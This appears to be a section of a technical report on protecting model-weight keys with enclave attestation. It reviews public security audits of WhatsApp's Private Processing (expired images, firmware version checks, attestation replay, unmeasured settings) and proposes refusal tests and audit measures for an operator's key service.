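The most detailed public evidence comes from the two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing mentioned in the previous section. That system protects users' messages rather than model weights, but it uses the same kind of version check. The user's phone fills the role of the key service, checking the enclave's attestation and sending messages only if it passes. If phones accept the wrong enclave, the messages sent to it are exposed, whereas releasing a weight key to the wrong enclave even once exposes the whole model.

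### The two audits

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. In February 2025, before launch, six consultants spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They assumed the attackers were Meta employees with physical access to the servers. They had the source code and also ran the enclaves under modified versions of the host software that starts virtual machines.

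After reporting its 28 findings, Trail of Bits spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes. It counted 16 as resolved, 4 as partly resolved and 8 as unresolved. The final report is dated August 2025. In April 2026 the firm published a summary, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, which says that negative testing (giving a system bad input and checking that it refuses) could have caught many of the problems.

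In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) describe NCC Group's audit from the first half of 2025. They mostly read source code but also ran some tests in development environments. Meta didn't fix five of the findings. It accepted the risk of four and left the fifth open pending planned work.

Both firms reported that old enclave images never expired and that the phone didn't check the firmware version against AMD's certificate. Meta made these mistakes despite having a large security team, so other operators could easily make them too.

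### Old images that never expired

Meta submits the hash of each approved enclave image to a log run by Cloudflare, which signs a proof that the image is in the log. A phone accepts an enclave only if the enclave presents this proof. The log works like an exact list of measurements. At the time of the audits, its entries never expired, so a malicious employee could have started an old image with a known flaw and sent users' traffic to it, just as the intruder starts release 1.1.

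NCC Group listed this among its three most notable findings. Trail of Bits rated it informational, its lowest severity level, perhaps because the service hadn't launched and so had few old images to exploit. In a deployment that releases a weight key, the same finding would be among the most serious possible, so operators should read an audit's informational findings too.

Hess and colleagues recommended a minimum version number in the WhatsApp app and, in the longer term, proofs that last only 24 hours. Meta instead made proofs for enclave images expire after three weeks. According to the third version of Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), dated 20 October 2026, Meta releases the base image weekly and lets it expire after a period "on the order of weeks", while models last for months.

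Meta can withdraw an image faster by adding it to a revocation list. It publishes a new list every three hours, and the signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. The enclave presents the list together with its attestation, so an intruder who controls the host could presumably delay a revocation by up to a day by continuing to supply the last list without the flawed image. If nobody revokes the image, it remains usable until its proof expires.

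Expiry also depends on a trustworthy clock. The white paper describes a processor time counter that the host can't influence and that the enclave sets at boot from an authenticated time source. The phone also sends its own time with each request, and the enclave uses the later of the two.

Meta has since separated the application from the base image, so different versions of the application can run on the same base. During the audit, when this was still a plan, Trail of Bits suggested giving each base image an SVN and refusing any application with a lower SVN, so that nobody could load a known-bad application onto a new base. The white paper describes checks on each application's hash, proof and expiry date, but not a minimum SVN. An operator with a similar design has to test whether old applications are refused on new base images, in addition to testing whether old base images are refused.

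### The firmware's own account of its version

The app already required a minimum platform version, but it checked the version stated in the attestation, which compromised firmware can falsify, instead of the version in AMD's certificate. In Hess and colleagues' example, a Meta engineer obtains a processor with an old boot loader, uses a flaw from 2021 to load malicious firmware, and reports the newest version numbers.

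Meta fixed this by checking the SVNs of all four firmware components in the certificate. However, the minimums are set in the app's source code, so Meta has to release a new version of the app to raise one, and phones without the update keep the old minimum. A key service can avoid this delay by reading its minimums from the key policy.

In Meta's system, the phone sends its minimum version numbers to the first enclave. When that enclave connects to the enclaves that run the models, it applies the phone's minimums or its own, whichever are higher. An outdated phone therefore can't weaken those later checks, but it still uses its old minimums to check the first enclave, which receives the messages.

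The GPU checks have a similar limit. At the time of the audit, the enclaves did not verify the GPU's attestation. They now do, and Meta hardcodes the accepted versions of some GPU firmware in the validation process. If the validation code is part of the enclave image, an old image accepts the GPU firmware that was current when Meta built it. To withdraw support for that firmware, Meta must also withdraw the image.

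### Replayed attestations and unknown machines

Trail of Bits also found that an attacker could reuse an attestation. The enclave created a key pair for encrypted connections, and the attestation showed that the public key belonged to a genuine enclave. But the attestation contained no nonce from the phone, so someone who extracted the private key once could present the same attestation to every later user from a computer without enclave hardware.

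Difficult attacks become much more useful when attackers can extract a key on their own hardware and use it elsewhere. Hess and colleagues describe engineers who buy an AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp image on it and tamper with its memory until they obtain the private key. They can make as many attempts as they like without being seen. They then bring the key into Meta's network and use it to read users' messages.

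Meta now includes a nonce from the phone's connection request in each attestation, and the phone checks that the nonce matches. The fix doesn't stop an attacker who still controls a running enclave, because that enclave can get a fresh attestation for each connection. Trail of Bits now recommends using a value derived from the handshake (the messages that set up the encrypted connection), which ties the attestation more closely to that connection.

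The processor the engineers bought would have worked because the phone accepted any genuine AMD processor. According to Hess and colleagues, signing keys extracted from AMD processors are freely available online, and AMD still issues certificates for those chips. An attacker could download one of these keys and sign an attestation with any nonce.

Trail of Bits recommended keeping a list of permitted chips and checking it against the chip identifier in AMD's certificate rather than the one in the attestation. Meta instead records each server's processor when it first enrols the server, and publishes a digest of the processor's certificate in the Cloudflare log. Meta can then detect an unexpected change of processor, and outsiders can look for unusual entries. Trail of Bits called this a partial fix, because it doesn't show where a processor came from or whether someone tampered with it before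 enrolment. Meta said that a future design would fully resolve the problem. The October 2026 white paper still describes a log of authorised hosts.

### An approved release with altered settings

An attacker may not need an old release if they can change what the current one does. WhatsApp's enclave loaded a disk image of settings from the host after the hardware had measured the enclave. One file in the image set environment variables, named values that programs read at startup. A malicious employee could use it to set `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load a chosen library into a program, and put the library on the same disk under the name of an ordinary data file. The attacker's code would then run with full privileges, while the attestation still showed the approved measurement.

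The enclave now accepts only a fixed set of variables, and their values can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes, up to 50 characters. This closes one route, but Trail of Bits found another in the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. Like the variables, these tables came from the host and were not measured. Meta now includes their expected hash in the measurement.

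So a correct measurement and an SVN of 2 don't guarantee that the invented operator's release 1.3 behaves as the reviewers expected. If an unmeasured setting could turn a vulnerable feature back on, an intruder could attack 1.3 without changing its SVN. The operator has to either include every file from the host in the measurement or treat it as hostile.

### Preparing the refusal tests

A test has to check what the system does as well as what it logs. In WhatsApp's enclaves, one program checked the proofs for models and prompts before the main service started. When Trail of Bits altered one of these files, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service still started. The auditors found a similar mistake in the switch for turning off inference. With inference turned off, one function returned an error message but still sent the user's request to the model.

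The invented operator should therefore count a test as passed only if the enclave doesn't receive the key. Three precautions make the result more reliable:

- **Use a decoy key.** If a test fails, the service hands a key to vulnerable software. The tests should request a key that protects nothing, under a copy of the real key policy. The auditor then has to confirm that the two policies match, apart from the changes a test needs.
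- **Run the good releases too.** A key service that refuses everyone would pass every refusal test. Releases 1.2 and 1.3 should get the decoy key from the same server immediately before and after each test.
- **Change one thing at a time.** If release 1.1 runs on a server with old firmware, a refusal doesn't show which check worked. The log has to give the expected reason.

If the policy has both a list of allowed measurements and a minimum SVN, the service may refuse 1.1 because its measurement isn't on the list, without ever comparing its SVN. To test the minimum, the operator has to add 1.1's measurement to the decoy policy's list.

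### Seven attempts that must fail

These tests assume that the operator uses a list together with a minimum SVN of 2, and that policy 42 is in force.

| Attempt | Expected result | Log entry to look for | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start release 1.1 | No key | SVN 1 is below the minimum of 2 | That the service refuses every other old build, or that no running copy of 1.1 holds the key |
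| Start 1.1 signed with SVN 2 | No key | Measurement not on the list | That the list is safe from someone who can edit it |
| Start 1.3 on old firmware | No key | Platform version below the minimum, or different from the certificate | That nobody has extracted the processor's root seed |
| Replay an attestation from 1.3 | No key | Nonce wrong or already used | That an attacker can't sign a fresh attestation |
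| Restore policy 41 | The service refuses to load it | Policy 41 found, 42 expected | That the service survives a rollback of more replicas |
| Give 1.1 a sealed key | The file doesn't open | None at the key service; an unsealing error on the test server | That no older sealed file exists |
| Start 1.3 in debugging mode | No key | Debugging enabled | That no setting turns on debugging features in the normal build |

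The test with old releases should cover every old build in the signing records, including the variant an engineer once made for a single rack. The operator should run it on a server it has already updated, because a policy might still allow version 1.1 on servers waiting for an update.

One test gives old version 1.1 a falsely high number, SVN 2. The operator should never sign this copy with its real release key, because the copy might leak. The tester can instead sign it with a separate test key and change the decoy policy to trust that key. If the operator's real policy has no list of measurements, the deployment will accept the old version and fail the test, which correctly shows that the policy depends entirely on careful signing. In a simpler version of the test, the tester changes the number without signing again, and the enclave should fail to start.

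To test whether the deployment refuses old firmware, the operator can keep one server unpatched or set the decoy policy's minimum version one higher than the version its servers have. Neither method would have revealed WhatsApp's fault, because uncompromised old firmware reports its real version. To detect that fault, the tester also needs a false attestation that contains a new version number but comes with a certificate for an old version. They can create a test certificate authority, configure a copy of the verifier to trust it, and sign the false attestation themselves.

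To test for replay, the tester records the messages from a successful request by version 1.3 and sends the attestation again over a new connection. If the key service has five replicas, the tester should try all of them, since a replica may not know which nonces the others have accepted. Repeating the test after a restart is also useful, because a restart could erase the record of used nonces. A reply that contains the weight key counts as a failure even if the tester can't decrypt it, because an attacker might have the private key.

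The test that restores an old policy should run on a separate copy of the key service, because a successful defence may stop the service from releasing any keys. Restoring the disk also reverts any log stored on it, so the service has to send its log to another machine. The operator should roll back as many replicas as the service is supposed to tolerate.

To test the sealed key on SGX, the tester needs two files from the same processor, one that release 1.3 sealed for SVN 2 and one that release 1.1 sealed last year. Release 1.1 should be unable to open the first file. It will still open the second, so the tester has to check whether the data key inside decrypts any copy of the weights. Neither test should add an entry to the key service's log, so the tester has to record the results on the server.

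**The debug build.** WhatsApp's app already required the debugging flag to be off, but it also accepted proofs from Cloudflare logs that Meta used for testing. Those logs had fewer access controls, so an employee could have registered a malicious image there. Meta now restricts the app to trusted logs. The operator should try a signed test build with the flag off and an SVN of 2. The service should refuse it because its measurement isn't on the list.

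The fault with WhatsApp's settings file suggests another test. The tester alters each file that the host gives to version 1.3, one at a time. Each time, the enclave should either reject the altered file or stop before it requests the key.

It seems sensible to run the tests after every change to the policy or the key service, and at least once a month. A request from version 1.1 should also alert the engineer on call. Running the test without warning that engineer will show whether anyone notices the request.

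### What an auditor can ask for

An outside auditor can't repeat every test each week but can tell from four measures whether the operator is withdrawing old releases. Suppose the operator accepts releases 1.2 and 1.3, and 1.2 is 150 days old.

| Measure | The operator's answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of releases now accepted | 2 | It may leave out test builds and variants |
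| Age of the oldest | 150 days | An old release may have no known flaw |
| Time from fix to withdrawal | 23 days for 1.1 | It may leave out the time spent on review |
| Date of the last refused attempt | Yesterday, in a test | The refusal may have had another cause |

An auditor can easily count the releases a policy accepts if the policy lists their measurements. If it specifies only a signer and a minimum security version number (SVN), the auditor has to count every build in the signing records with a high enough SVN. If those records are incomplete, the true number is unknown.

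The age of the oldest release on the allowed list is mainly a reason to ask why that release is still allowed. The operator keeps version 1.2 as a fallback, which is sensible as long as someone still checks it for new flaws. A release that nobody would use in an outage should not be on the list.

The third measure is the most informative, but the operator can make it look better by choosing when to start counting. The 23 days began when 1.2 entered the policy. If review had taken 12 days before that, 1.1 would have stayed usable for 35 days after the team wrote the fix. The count should start when the team writes the fix and end when a test shows that the service refuses the old release.

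The last measure needs the most care. If the log contains no refusals, it may be that nobody has tried an old release, that the service is accepting everything, or that it is failing to record refusals. Regular tests remove most of this doubt. The auditor should ask for test refusals and unexplained refusals to be listed separately, because an unexplained request from release 1.1 may come from an intruder.

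Outsiders can estimate some of these figures for WhatsApp. With weekly releases and a three-week expiry, phones should accept about three base images at a time, none with a proof more than 21 days old. Cloudflare's log gives the submission times, so researchers can check this without asking Meta. The log can't show refused attempts, because the refusals happen on users' phones.
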